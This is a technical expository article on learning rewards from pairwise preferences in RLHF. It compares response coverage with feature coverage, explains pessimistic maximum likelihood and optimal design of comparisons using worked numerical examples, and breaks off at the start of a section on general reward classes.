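# Feature coverage and response coverage in learning rewards from preferences

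## Learning a reward from comparisons, and two meanings of coverage

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments when nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. People compare pairs of answers, a statistical procedure turns their choices into a numerical score called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that its answers score higher. Developers often collect the comparisons once, in advance. The trained model then writes answers that nobody compared, and the reward is useful only if the old comparisons provide information about these new answers. Coverage is the general name for the conditions under which they do.

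*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) uses InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, as its typical example. InstructGPT's developers drew prompts from an existing collection, had existing models write several responses to each, and asked a human labeller to rank them. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, so the basic unit of data is a single comparison, which consists of a prompt $x$, two responses, and a label marking the one the labeller preferred.

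A policy $\pi$ is a language model that assigns a probability $\pi(y|x)$ to each response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference training. The responses being compared usually come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ but can also come from other models, so we write their distribution separately as $\mu(y|x)$.

### From comparisons to a reward

Raters are noisy. The same person may prefer one answer today and the other tomorrow, especially when the two are close. The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, handles this by tying the probability of a choice to the gap in reward:

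$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $r^*$ is the true reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If two responses have equal reward, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one has a reward higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if higher by 3, 95%. The model cannot represent a rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because no $r^*$ fits those preferences. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) explicitly sets such preferences aside, as does most of the theory.

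To learn a reward, one first fixes a reward class, the set of functions the learner may choose from. Maximum likelihood then picks the member of the class that makes the recorded labels most probable, which amounts to minimizing

$$-\sum_{i} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^+) - r(x_i, y_i^-)\big)$$

where $y_i^+$ is the response the rater preferred in comparison $i$ and $y_i^-$ the one the rater turned down. A term is close to zero when $r$ puts the preferred response well ahead, and it grows when $r$ has the pair the wrong way round. In practice the reward class is usually a neural network: a language model with an added output that produces one number.

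Both formulas contain only differences between two responses to the same prompt. Add 5 to the reward of every possible answer to "Explain photosynthesis" and no probability changes, so no quantity of comparisons can detect the shift. The most one can hope for, as Song and colleagues put it formally, is a learned reward $\hat r$ that matches $r^*$ up to some constant $c(x)$ for each prompt:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\mu}\big[(\hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y) - c(x))^2\big] \le \varepsilon$$

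The unknown constant does not matter, because a policy only chooses among responses to the same prompt. The main limitation is that the inequality bounds only the average error under $\mu$, so a reward can satisfy it and still be badly wrong on responses that $\mu$ almost never produces.

Policy training then moves probability toward responses with high $\hat r$. Some of those responses are good and others are only overrated, and the harder one optimizes, the more of the apparent gain comes from overrating. Past some point the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls, which is called overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels. As they optimized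 against a proxy, the gold score first rose and then fell. They attributed the drop mainly to responses outside the proxy's training distribution. In their example, a proxy learns "longer is better" from data where that holds and keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

### Response coverage

The most direct safeguard is to require that the target policy never favours a response much more than the data did. Response coverage is a bound on the density ratio:

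$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}$$

with the conventions that $0/0$ counts as 0 and a positive number over 0 counts as infinity. The ratio matters because it controls how reward error carries over from the data to the policy. Write $e(y)$ for the squared error on response $y$. Then

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,e(y) = \sum_y \mu(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,e(y) \le C \sum_y \mu(y)\,e(y)$$

so average squared error under the policy is at most $C$ times average squared error on the data. If the error is 0.01 on the data and $C$ is 100, the guarantee has decayed to an error of 1, which on most reward scales is no guarantee. A number that plays this role is a coverage coefficient. Song and colleagues use the same step to bound how far a trained policy falls short of the best one by a multiple of $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, provided $C$ is large enough for every policy that training might return.

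This condition is very hard to meet for text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, and a data set contains a negligible fraction of them. If we use frequencies in the data set itself, every response that nobody sampled has frequency zero, so the ratio is infinite for any policy that might write one.

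The right denominator is the distribution $\mu$ behind the data, and a language model gives nearly every string some tiny positive probability. But the ratio for a whole response can still be huge, because it is the product of the ratios for its tokens. Suppose the new policy makes each token of some 200-token answer 10% more likely than $\mu$ did. The ratio for the answer is then $1.1^{200}$, or about 190 million. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, a survey of learning from fixed data, call this exponential growth the curse of horizon. It goes away only if the per-token ratios shrink toward 1 as responses get longer, which keeps the policy close to the data.

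Some policies stay within the bound, such as best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. A response can be selected only if it is among the $n$ draws, so the ratio never exceeds $n$ when the comparisons also came from the reference policy. Reinforcement learning has no built-in cap on the ratio, which is one reason practitioners add a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

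The bound multiplies $C$ by the average error under $\mu$, so even when $C$ is small, that error has to be small too. A new long response sampled from $\mu$ almost never appears in the comparison data. If the reward class contains every possible function, the comparisons put no constraint on that response's reward.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) analyzes that case with a model in which each possible response has its own reward, drawn independently from one normal distribution, so knowing the reward of one response doesn't help predict any other. With $M$ comparisons, at most $2M$ responses appear in the data. The best estimate for every other response is still the common mean, so choosing one of them gives no expected gain. The only way to gain is to pick the best of the compared responses, and the maximum of many normal draws grows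 very slowly with their number. If $p$ is the fraction of all responses that suit a given prompt, the expected gain is at most $\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$ standard deviations of reward. With $p = 1$, this bound is about 3.8 for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so five hundred times the data raises it by only 37%. Distance from the reference policy also limits the gain, to $\sqrt{2K}$, where $K$ caps the KL divergence (the average, under the new policy, of the logarithm of the density ratio). Allowing a divergence much larger than $\log(pM)$ therefore adds no gain that the comparisons can support.

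They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy on noiseless labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance in peak gold reward across data sizes, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the results for this proxy show very slow growth but do not distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$.

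Aouad and colleagues evaluated the proxies on 128 prompts held out of training, so the proxies scored responses to prompts that appeared in no comparison. The gain would have been zero if comparisons gave no information about uncompared responses, but it was positive and grew with the data. Something in the neural reward models therefore carried information from compared responses to new ones. The model accommodates this through $p$, which its authors describe as a stylized measure of how preference data generalizes across prompts, so its good fit is not evidence that real rewards have no structure.

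### Feature coverage

Theorists usually model that something as a feature map, a function $\phi(x,y)$ that turns a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ into a list of $d$ numbers. If the reward depends on the response only through those numbers, two responses with the same features have the same reward, however different their wording. In the simplest version, the linear reward class, the reward is $\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)$, where the features are fixed and only the weights $\theta$ are learned.

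Suppose a rater cares only about accuracy and brevity, each graded from 0 to 10, and her reward is 0.5 times accuracy plus 0.2 times brevity. If she compares many pairs of equally brief replies with accuracy 8 and 6, the gap in reward is 1, so she picks the more accurate reply 73% of the time, and we can recover the weight of 0.5 from that frequency. Pairs with equal accuracy but brevity of 9 and 4 reveal the other weight in the same way. A reply with accuracy 9 and brevity 9, of a kind that no model ever sampled, has an infinite density ratio, but its reward relative to any other reply is still known. Against a reply with accuracy 8 and brevity 4, it leads by 1.5 and should win 82% of the time.

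For this to work, the compared pairs must differ enough along every feature direction that the target policy uses, a condition called feature coverage. Jiang and Xie note that this kind of coverage can hold with a finite coefficient even where the density ratio is infinite.

It can also fail on a large data set that looks varied. If the two replies in each pair are always equally brief, brevity cancels out of every difference, and a weight of −0.2 fits the labels as well as 0.2. Having both short and long replies in the data set doesn't help unless some comparisons pair a short reply with a long one. The difference covariance, a matrix built from these within-pair differences, makes this condition exact. A subtler failure occurs when brevity and accuracy always rise together by the same amount. The labels then determine only the sum of the two weights, 0.7. That is enough to rank more replies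 of the same kind, but it is useless once a policy has learned to produce brief nonsense. The proxy that overrates long answers has the same problem, because length and quality rise together in its training data but no longer do so under optimization.

### Pessimism

No data set covers everything, so a learner also needs a rule for what to do where coverage is poor. Suppose raters score two options between 0 and 1. They have scored option A 1,000 times, with an average of 0.60, and option B once, with a lucky score of 0.95. A learner that picks the option with the higher observed average will choose B, even though B's true average is 0.30, about half of A's.

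Pessimism means choosing by the lowest value consistent with the data. A standard 95% confidence interval for A is 0.60 plus or minus about 0.04, so its lower end is 0.56. One score says almost nothing about B, whose interval spans the whole scale and has its lower end at 0. Pessimism picks A. The general guarantee takes one line. Write $R(a)$ for the true value of option $a$, $L(a)$ for its lower bound, $\hat a$ for the choice with the highest lower bound and $a^*$ for the best option. As long as the bounds hold, $R(\hat a) \ge L(\hat a) \ge L(a^*)$, so

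$$R(a^*) - R(\hat a) \le R(a^*) - L(a^*)$$

The loss depends only on how uncertain the data leave the best option, not on uncertainty about bad options. The same inequality holds with any other option in place of $a^*$, so a pessimistic learner does nearly as well as the best option that the data cover well. If B had been excellent but had only a single rating, a pessimistic learner would have passed it over.

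Collecting more data in the same proportions does not always fix the naive rule. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) proves that choosing the highest observed average can leave a constant error even when the best option makes up nearly all of the data, while the error of the lower-bound rule shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the sample size. Zhu and colleagues found the same difference for comparisons. In their four-option problem with a linear reward, acting on the maximum-likelihood reward has an expected loss of at least 0.1 for every sample size above one, but the loss of the pessimistic choice goes to zero as comparisons accumulate.

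With a linear reward, the uncertainty is about feature directions instead of individual responses. A pessimistic learner can then credit a response that nobody has sampled, as long as the comparisons varied the features that distinguish it. Whether it should do so depends on how many comparisons the linear assumption saves, how far from the data its guarantees extend, and whether the assumption is true of the neural reward models in use. Zhu and colleagues take $\phi$ as known and fixed, but acknowledge in a footnote that InstructGPT's features can change during reward training.

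## Coverage of feature directions when the reward is linear

When the reward has the form $\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)$ with known features, comparisons can only provide information about the weights $\theta$. Zhu and colleagues worked out how precisely a fixed set of comparisons determines the weights in each direction of feature space, and how much reward a policy can lose in directions the comparisons determine poorly.

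Take one prompt with three possible responses and two features:

$$\phi(y_1) = (1,0), \qquad \phi(y_2) = (\tfrac12,\tfrac12), \qquad \phi(y_3) = (0,1)$$

The true weights are (1, 10), so the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. Raters compare only $y_1$ with $y_2$, and nobody samples $y_3$, the best of the three. We adapted this example from Song and colleagues, who print the weights as (10, 1). Those weights would make $y_1$ the best and contradict their conclusion that training should favour $y_3$, so we swapped them.

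### The difference covariance

The Bradley-Terry model depends only on reward gaps, so a comparison carries information about $\theta$ only through the difference between the features of its two responses. Write $z_i = \phi(x_i,y_i^+) - \phi(x_i,y_i^-)$ for that difference in comparison $i$. The difference covariance is

$$\Sigma_D = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_i z_i^\top, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad w^\top\Sigma_D w = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (w\cdot z_i)^2$$

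for any vector $w$. Suppose $w$ is the error in the fitted weights. Then $w\cdot z_i$ is the resulting error in the predicted reward gap for comparison $i$, and $w^\top\Sigma_D w$ is the mean squared error over all compared pairs. We write its square root as $\|w\|_{\Sigma_D}$. It counts an error in the weights only to the extent that the error changes a prediction about a pair that raters compared.

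In the example every $z_i$ is $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ or its negative, which gives

$$\Sigma_D = \frac14\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix has eigenvalue ½ along the direction $(-1,1)$ and eigenvalue 0 along $(1,1)$, so the comparisons contain no information about a change that adds the same amount to both weights. This is harmless for the three responses because each has features that sum to 1, so adding 5 to both weights adds 5 to all three rewards.

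It would matter for a fourth response $y_4$ with features (1, 1) and a true reward of 11. The weights (1, 10) and (−4.5, 4.5) make identical predictions for every comparison of $y_1$ with $y_2$, but they give $y_4$ rewards of 11 and 0, respectively. No number of further comparisons between $y_1$ and $y_2$ would show which weights are right.

Offline reinforcement learning with directly observed rewards normally measures coverage with the ordinary feature covariance, the average of $\phi\phi^\top$. In the example, that matrix is invertible because $\phi(y_1)$ and $\phi(y_2)$ point in different directions, so $y_4$ would wrongly count as covered. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) therefore imposes one condition on the ordinary covariance, to learn how an environment responds to actions, and another on the difference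 covariance, to learn the reward.

### How precisely comparisons determine the weights

Suppose that every feature vector has length at most $L$ and that the true weights $\theta^*$ have length at most $B$, so no reward is larger than $LB$ in size. Suppose also that the raters' labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with reward $\theta^*\cdot\phi$. Zhu and colleagues prove in their Lemma 3.1 that the maximum-likelihood weights $\hat\theta$ satisfy, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

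$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma_D+\lambda I} \;\le\; c_0\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}$$

where $c_0$ is a fixed numerical constant and $\lambda$ is any positive number. (They also require the weights to sum to zero. In the three-response example this costs nothing, since we can shift both weights by −5.5.)

The term $d/n$ comes from noise in the labels. At the true weights, the slope of the loss is an average of the differences $z_i$, each multiplied by how far label $i$ departed from its probability. These departures have mean zero, so they largely cancel. Measured relative to $\Sigma_D$, the remainder has a squared size of order $1/n$ in each of the $d$ directions, or $d/n$ in total. The failure probability $\delta$ matters much less, since lowering it from 5% to 0.1% adds only about 4 to the numerator, which is negligible when $d$ is in the hundreds.

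The factor $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. If the curvature is weak, a little noise can move the minimum a long way. For a single comparison the curvature equals the slope of the logistic function at the reward gap $t$,

$$\sigma'(t) = \frac{1}{2+e^{t}+e^{-t}}$$

which is ¼ at a gap of 0, about 1/150 at a gap of 5, and about 1/22,000 at a gap of 10. A rater facing a gap of 5 picks the better response 99.3% of the time, and one facing a gap of 6 picks it 99.8% of the time, so telling these gaps apart takes a great many labels.

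The lemma sets $\gamma$ to the slope at the largest possible reward gap, and that slope shrinks exponentially as the reward range grows. Rewards between $-LB$ and $LB$ can differ by $2LB$, and the proof in the appendix uses this gap, but the lemma as printed uses $LB$. For $LB=5$, $1/\gamma$ is about 22,000 with a gap of $2LB$ and about 150 with a gap of $LB$. The smaller figure is right only if the rewards of compared responses never differ by more than 5.

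Both numbers are worst cases. In the example we can calculate the precision directly. The gap between $y_1$ and $y_2$ is 4.5, raters prefer $y_2$ 98.9% of the time, and the logistic slope is 0.0109. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of the estimated gap is $1/\sqrt{1000\times 0.0109}$, or about 0.30. If the two responses were equally good, it would be 0.06. One-sided comparisons therefore make the estimate less precise, but in large samples the standard error grows only as $1/\sqrt\gamma$, because nearly certain labels also contribute little noise. The lemma's bound grows as $1/\gamma$ because it doesn't account for this lower noise.

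The remaining term, $\lambda B^2$, deals with directions like (1, 1) in which the comparisons do not vary. Adding $\lambda I$ to $\Sigma_D$ makes the matrix invertible by treating the data as if they varied slightly in every direction. Zhu and colleagues suggest $\lambda = (d+\log(1/\delta))/(B^2\gamma^2 n)$, which makes the two terms under the root equal. With that choice, the lemma bounds the error in an uncovered direction by a constant times $B$, which, up to the constant, already follows from our assumption that the weights are no longer than $B$.

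### From weights to responses

Policy training needs the reward of responses that may not be in the data. Let $u$ be the difference between the features of two responses. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

$$|(\hat\theta-\theta^*)\cdot u| \;\le\; \|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma_D}\cdot\|u\|_{\Sigma_D^{-1}}, \qquad \|u\|_{\Sigma_D^{-1}}=\sqrt{u^\top\Sigma_D^{-1}u}$$

The first factor on the right is the typical error on compared pairs, and the second is the coverage coefficient for the linear class. The coefficient shrinks as the compared pairs differ more along $u$. If $\Sigma_D$ has no inverse, as in the example, we invert it only on the directions the data cover and set the coefficient to infinity when $u$ has a component outside them.

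The features change by $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ from $y_2$ to $y_3$, the same change as from $y_1$ to $y_2$, so the gap is again 4.5 and the coefficient is 1. The change from $y_1$ to $y_3$ is twice as large, so the coefficient is 2. With 1,000 comparisons, we can estimate $y_3$'s advantage of 4.5 over $y_2$ with a standard error of 0.30, and its advantage of 9 over $y_1$ with a standard error of 0.61, even though the density ratio for $y_3$ is infinite.

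Standard policy training maximizes the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy for that objective is

$$\pi(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With a uniform reference policy and $\beta=1$, the policy gives probabilities of about 0.989 to $y_3$, 0.011 to $y_2$ and 0.0001 to $y_1$. If the estimated gap is one standard error too low, at 4.2 instead of 4.5, the probability of $y_3$ is still 0.985. So the policy correctly puts nearly all its weight on a response that no rater saw.

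### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

A learner also has to avoid responses such as $y_4$, whose learned reward could be almost anything. Zhu and colleagues start from the set of weights that the lemma leaves plausible,

$$\Theta = \big\{\theta : \|\theta-\hat\theta\|_{\Sigma_D+\lambda I}\le f\big\}$$

where $f$ is the right-hand side of the lemma. This set is an ellipsoid around $\hat\theta$. Along an eigenvector of $\Sigma_D$ with eigenvalue $s$ it extends a distance of $f/\sqrt{s+\lambda}$ each way, so it is thin in well-covered directions and long in poorly covered ones.

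Their algorithm, pessimistic maximum likelihood, gives each policy the lowest value that any weights in the ellipsoid assign to it, and returns the policy for which this value is highest. For linear rewards the lowest value has a closed form. Write $\bar\phi(\pi)$ for the average features of the policy's responses over prompts. Then

$$\hat J(\pi) = \big(\bar\phi(\pi)-v\big)\cdot\hat\theta \;-\; f\cdot\big\|\bar\phi(\pi)-v\big\|_{(\Sigma_D+\lambda I)^{-1}}$$

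The pessimistic estimate is the ordinary estimate minus a penalty proportional to the coverage coefficient. The vector $v$ is a fixed reference point, and without it pessimism can fail on very easy problems.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with two actions whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The compared pairs differ by (0, 1), so the data determine the second weight but give no information about the first. With $v=0$, the algorithm computes the lowest possible value of each action separately. Both values depend on the first weight, so both penalties grow without bound as $\lambda$ goes to zero, even though the comparisons determine which action is better. Subtracting $v=(1,0)$ changes the features to (0, 1) and (0, 0), and neither coefficient exceeds 1.

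Subtracting $v$ does not change how policies rank under any single set of weights. It removes the uncertainty that all policies share, which comparisons can never resolve because they depend only on differences in reward. Zhu and colleagues recommend the most common feature vector in the data as $v$. Another natural choice is $\bar\phi(\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which makes the penalty depend on how far the policy's average features are from the reference policy's.

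In the running example, let $v=\phi(y_1)$. The response $y_2$ has an estimated lead of 4.5 and a penalty of $f$, and $y_3$ has a lead of 9 and a penalty of $2f$. The pessimistic score of $y_3$ is therefore twice that of $y_2$, so the algorithm chooses $y_3$ whenever the data show that $y_2$ is reliably better than $y_1$. It does not choose $y_4$, because the penalty for $y_4$ grows like $1/\sqrt\lambda$. The true reward of $y_4$ is one unit higher than that of $y_3$, but the algorithm could not have learned this from the data.

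The resulting guarantee is their Theorem 3.2. With $J$ for the true average reward and $\pi^*$ for the policy that maximizes it,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\; c_0\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}\;\cdot\;\big\|\bar\phi(\pi^*)-v\big\|_{(\Sigma_D+\lambda I)^{-1}}$$

As with two options, the loss is at most the gap between the true value of $\pi^*$ and its pessimistic value. Both values are computed with weights inside the ellipsoid, so they differ by at most $2f$ times the coefficient. This bound does not cover a learner that maximizes value under $\hat\theta$, because its loss also depends on the error at the policy it chooses.

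The coefficient uses features averaged over prompts, which is more lenient than requiring coverage on each prompt. If a policy moves by +1 along an uncovered direction on half the prompts and by −1 on the other half, the two errors cancel in the average reward. Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets*, show that an earlier guarantee was looser because it took the norm before averaging. In their setting, where raters score responses directly, replacing the ellipsoidal plausible set with a box (after rescaling by $\Sigma_D^{1/2}$) gives a guarantee that is never worse, up to logarithmic factors, and is better by a factor of up to $\sqrt d$ when the target lies along a single axis of the rescaled space.

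The dependence on coverage cannot be improved in general. Zhu and colleagues prove that every method loses at least a constant times $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ on some problem with a coverage coefficient of at most $\Lambda$. The bound holds when $\Lambda\ge2$, $d>6$, and $n$ is at least a constant times $d\Lambda^2$. Pessimistic maximum likelihood matches this rate, apart from constants and the dependence on $\gamma$.

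### A problem that more data does not fix

The four-option problem on which plain maximum likelihood keeps failing, from Theorem 3.9, has a single prompt and true weights (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

| Action | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | $n-1$ with $a_2$ |
| $a_2$ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | $n-1$ with $a_1$, one with $a_3$ |
| $a_3$ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | one with $a_2$ |
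| $a_4$ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | none |

In the single comparison between $a_2$ and $a_3$, $a_2$ wins with probability 27% even though it is worse by 1. When it wins, the learner estimates a positive first weight and chooses $a_1$ or $a_2$, each at least 1 worse than $a_4$. The other $n-1$ comparisons cannot correct this, because they are between $a_1$ and $a_2$, which have the same first feature. Zhu and colleagues bound the expected loss from below by $0.26\times0.5\times1=0.13$, which gives the theorem's figure of 0.1, though the printed argument for this step requires $n$ above 500, not just above 1.

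We now measure everything relative to $a_3$, whose features are all zero. Only one of the $n$ comparisons varies the first feature, so the coefficient for $a_2$ is $\sqrt n$. This cancels the $1/\sqrt n$ in the error of the weights, so the uncertainty about $a_2$ never shrinks. For $a_4$ the relevant difference is (0, 1, 0), the same as between $a_1$ and $a_2$, so its coefficient is $\sqrt{n/(n-1)}$, which is nearly 1. Pessimistic maximum likelihood therefore has a loss of order $1/\sqrt n$, and with enough data it selects $a_4$, even though no rater compared it with another response.

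They also simulated the problem with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeating each size 100 times. As the data grew, the error of the maximum-likelihood weights in the $\Sigma_D$ norm fell and the loss of the pessimistic policy went away, but the loss of the policy based on the maximum-likelihood weights did not. A reward model can therefore keep improving on held-out comparisons from the same source without becoming safer to optimize. The construction is artificial because it has only one comparison along the first feature, however large $n$ is, but preference data can come close to this when some property of responses appears in only a few pairs.

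### Response coverage implies feature coverage

The three-response example has feature coverage without response coverage. Response coverage does imply feature coverage, because a bound on the density ratio gives a bound on the coefficient for any choice of features.

Suppose both responses in each comparison come independently from $\mu(\cdot|x)$, and let $\Sigma$ be the matrix that $\Sigma_D$ approaches as comparisons accumulate. Write $m(x)$ for the average of $\phi(x,y)$ under $\mu$. Two independent draws differ, in mean square, by twice the variance, so

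$$w^\top\Sigma w = 2\,\mathbb E_{x}\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\mu}\big[(w\cdot(\phi(x,y)-m(x)))^2\big]$$

Let $\pi$ be a target policy with $\pi(y|x)\le C\mu(y|x)$ everywhere, and let $u=\mathbb E_x\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[\phi(x,y)-m(x)]$ be the amount by which its average features differ from those of the data. For any $w$,

$$(w\cdot u)^2 \le \mathbb E_x\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[(w\cdot(\phi-m))^2\big] \le C\,\mathbb E_x\mathbb E_{y\sim\mu}\big[(w\cdot(\phi-m))^2\big] = \frac C2\,w^\top\Sigma w$$

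The first step holds because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, and the second uses the density ratio. The coverage coefficient of $u$ is the largest possible value of $|w\cdot u|/\|w\|_\Sigma$, so it is at most $\sqrt{C/2}$.

Best-of-8 sampling, for instance, has a density ratio of at most 8 when the comparisons come from the same reference policy. Its coefficient is then at most 2, even if $\phi$ has thousands of entries. A small coefficient does not imply a small density ratio. For example, $y_3$ has a coefficient of 1 or 2 but an infinite density ratio. For a linear reward, feature coverage is therefore the weaker requirement, and a learner who can rely on linearity can give guarantees for strictly more policies.

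### Choosing which pairs to compare

So far we have assumed that the set of comparisons is fixed. A developer who hasn't yet bought labels can choose which pairs to compare, and may want the coefficient to be small for every pair of responses, including those that a future policy might produce. Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz showed in 1960 how small the coefficient can be made for all pairs at once.

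Let $Z$ be the set of feature differences of all candidate pairs, and suppose it is closed, bounded and spans all $d$ dimensions. A design assigns each pair a share of the comparisons, and each design has its own difference covariance $\Sigma$. The theorem guarantees a design on at most $d(d+1)/2$ pairs with

$$\max_{z\in Z}\; z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z = d$$

so no pair has a squared coefficient above $d$. No design does better. Averaged over the design's own pairs, $z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$ equals the trace of $\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma$, which is $d$, and a maximum cannot be below an average. The number $d(d+1)/2$ is how many free entries a symmetric $d\times d$ matrix has. As *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) states the theorem, the design that minimizes the largest coefficient is also the one that maximizes the determinant of $\Sigma$, which is usually easier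 to compute.

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) interprets the set of vectors with $z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z\le d$ as the smallest ellipsoid that contains all of $Z$. Every pair that the design uses must lie on the surface of this ellipsoid, because an average can equal the maximum only if all its terms do. The design therefore uses only extreme pairs and leaves out those with moderate differences.

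None of this requires labels, because $\Sigma$ depends only on features. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) uses the theorem to pick a subset of pairs from an existing pool before labeling. It computes the weighting with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a standard method that builds it up step by step. Zhu and colleagues suggest a simpler rule for collecting data in rounds, where the next comparison is always the pair whose coefficient is currently largest. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024) extends the theorem to the case where raters rank whole lists, so all the pairs in a list are selected together.

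The theorem comes from linear regression, where a measurement is equally noisy whatever its true value. The noise in a comparison depends on the reward gap, as the running example shows. Among the first three responses, the optimal design would compare $y_1$ with $y_3$, the pair that is furthest apart, which would keep every coefficient at or below 1. But the reward gap between them is 9, so raters would prefer $y_3$ in 99.99% of comparisons. In 1,000 comparisons there is an 88% chance that all the labels agree, and if they do, a gap of 9 is indistinguishable from a gap of 20. Comparing $y_1$ with $y_2$, which are closer in reward, gives an estimate of the gap between $y_1$ and $y_3$ to within 0.61. In a single direction, the most informative pairs are about 2.4 apart in reward, which means raters prefer the higher-reward response 92% of the time.

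*An Experimental Design Approach for Regret Minimization in Logistic Bandits* (2022) deals with this by weighting each pair by the slope of the logistic function. In general, the simple bound on the coefficient contains a curvature factor such as $1/\gamma$ as well as $d$. The best design also depends on the unknown weights, so one needs a rough estimate of them before choosing most of the pairs.

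Another objection is that a design that keeps every coefficient low collects labels for directions that no sensible policy would use, while the guarantee for pessimistic learning requires coverage only of the best policy's direction. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) observes that existing uses of optimal design mostly aim to learn preferences or reward models accurately, which is a different goal from finding the best policy.

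### What the guarantee costs in comparisons

Even with an optimal design, the number of features is expensive. The error in the weights is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ and the coefficient can be as large as $\sqrt d$. Ignoring constants, the error in the reward gap between two responses is therefore at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac dn}\cdot\sqrt d = \frac{d}{\sqrt n}$$

A language model with 7 or 8 billion parameters typically has a hidden vector of 4,096 numbers. If those numbers are the features and there are 100,000 comparisons, the error bound is $4096/316$, or about 13. A gap of 3 on the Bradley-Terry scale already means a 95% preference, so a bound of 13 provides no useful guarantee. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about 1.7 billion comparisons. The design also becomes impractical, because it may require up to 8.4 million different pairs. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based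 Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) cites a construction that uses only $d$ pairs, but it is optimal only up to a factor of order $\sqrt d$.

The bound is much too loose for a single pair of responses fixed in advance. In large samples, the error for that pair is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, or about 0.2 with the same numbers. The bound has another factor of $\sqrt d$ because policy training chooses its responses after the reward has been fitted to the labels, and searches for those with the highest learned reward. If training can move the features in any direction, it can align them with the error in the learned weights, which is the linear form of overoptimization.

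The outlook improves considerably if the data and the target policy use only a few directions. In the proof of the lemma, $d$ is an upper bound for the sum

$$\sum_{j=1}^d \frac{s_j}{s_j+\lambda}$$

where the $s_j$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_D$. A direction adds almost 1 to this sum if the comparisons vary much more than $\lambda$ along it, and almost nothing if they vary much less, so the sum acts as an effective dimension. If it is 30, the bound with 100,000 comparisons drops to $30/316$, or about 0.1, which would move a 50% preference to at most 52.5%. Zhu and colleagues expect the features of meaningful text to lie on a low-dimensional surface, but they do not measure this.

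Constants can cancel much of that gain. If reward gaps go up to 5, the lemma's factor of 150 raises 0.1 to 14, and even the smaller large-sample factor of $\sqrt{150}$ raises it to 1.2. The number of pairs can also overstate the amount of data. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, but in the guarantee that Zhu and colleagues prove for rankings split into pairs, each ranking counts as one observation. The low effective dimension also helps only policies that stay within the 30 directions. If training pushes the features along one of the other 4,066, the coefficient for that policy can be arbitrarily large, however many comparisons there are along the 30.

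## How the assumed reward class sets the coverage requirement

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) defines a coverage coefficient for any reward class, including neural networks. The coefficient measures how large a reward function's error can be on the target policy when its error on the compared pairs is small. The measures used so far, a norm computed from known features for feature coverage and a density ratio for response coverage, are special cases of it. Whether a dataset covers a policy can therefore depend on the assumed reward class.

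### A coefficient for any reward class

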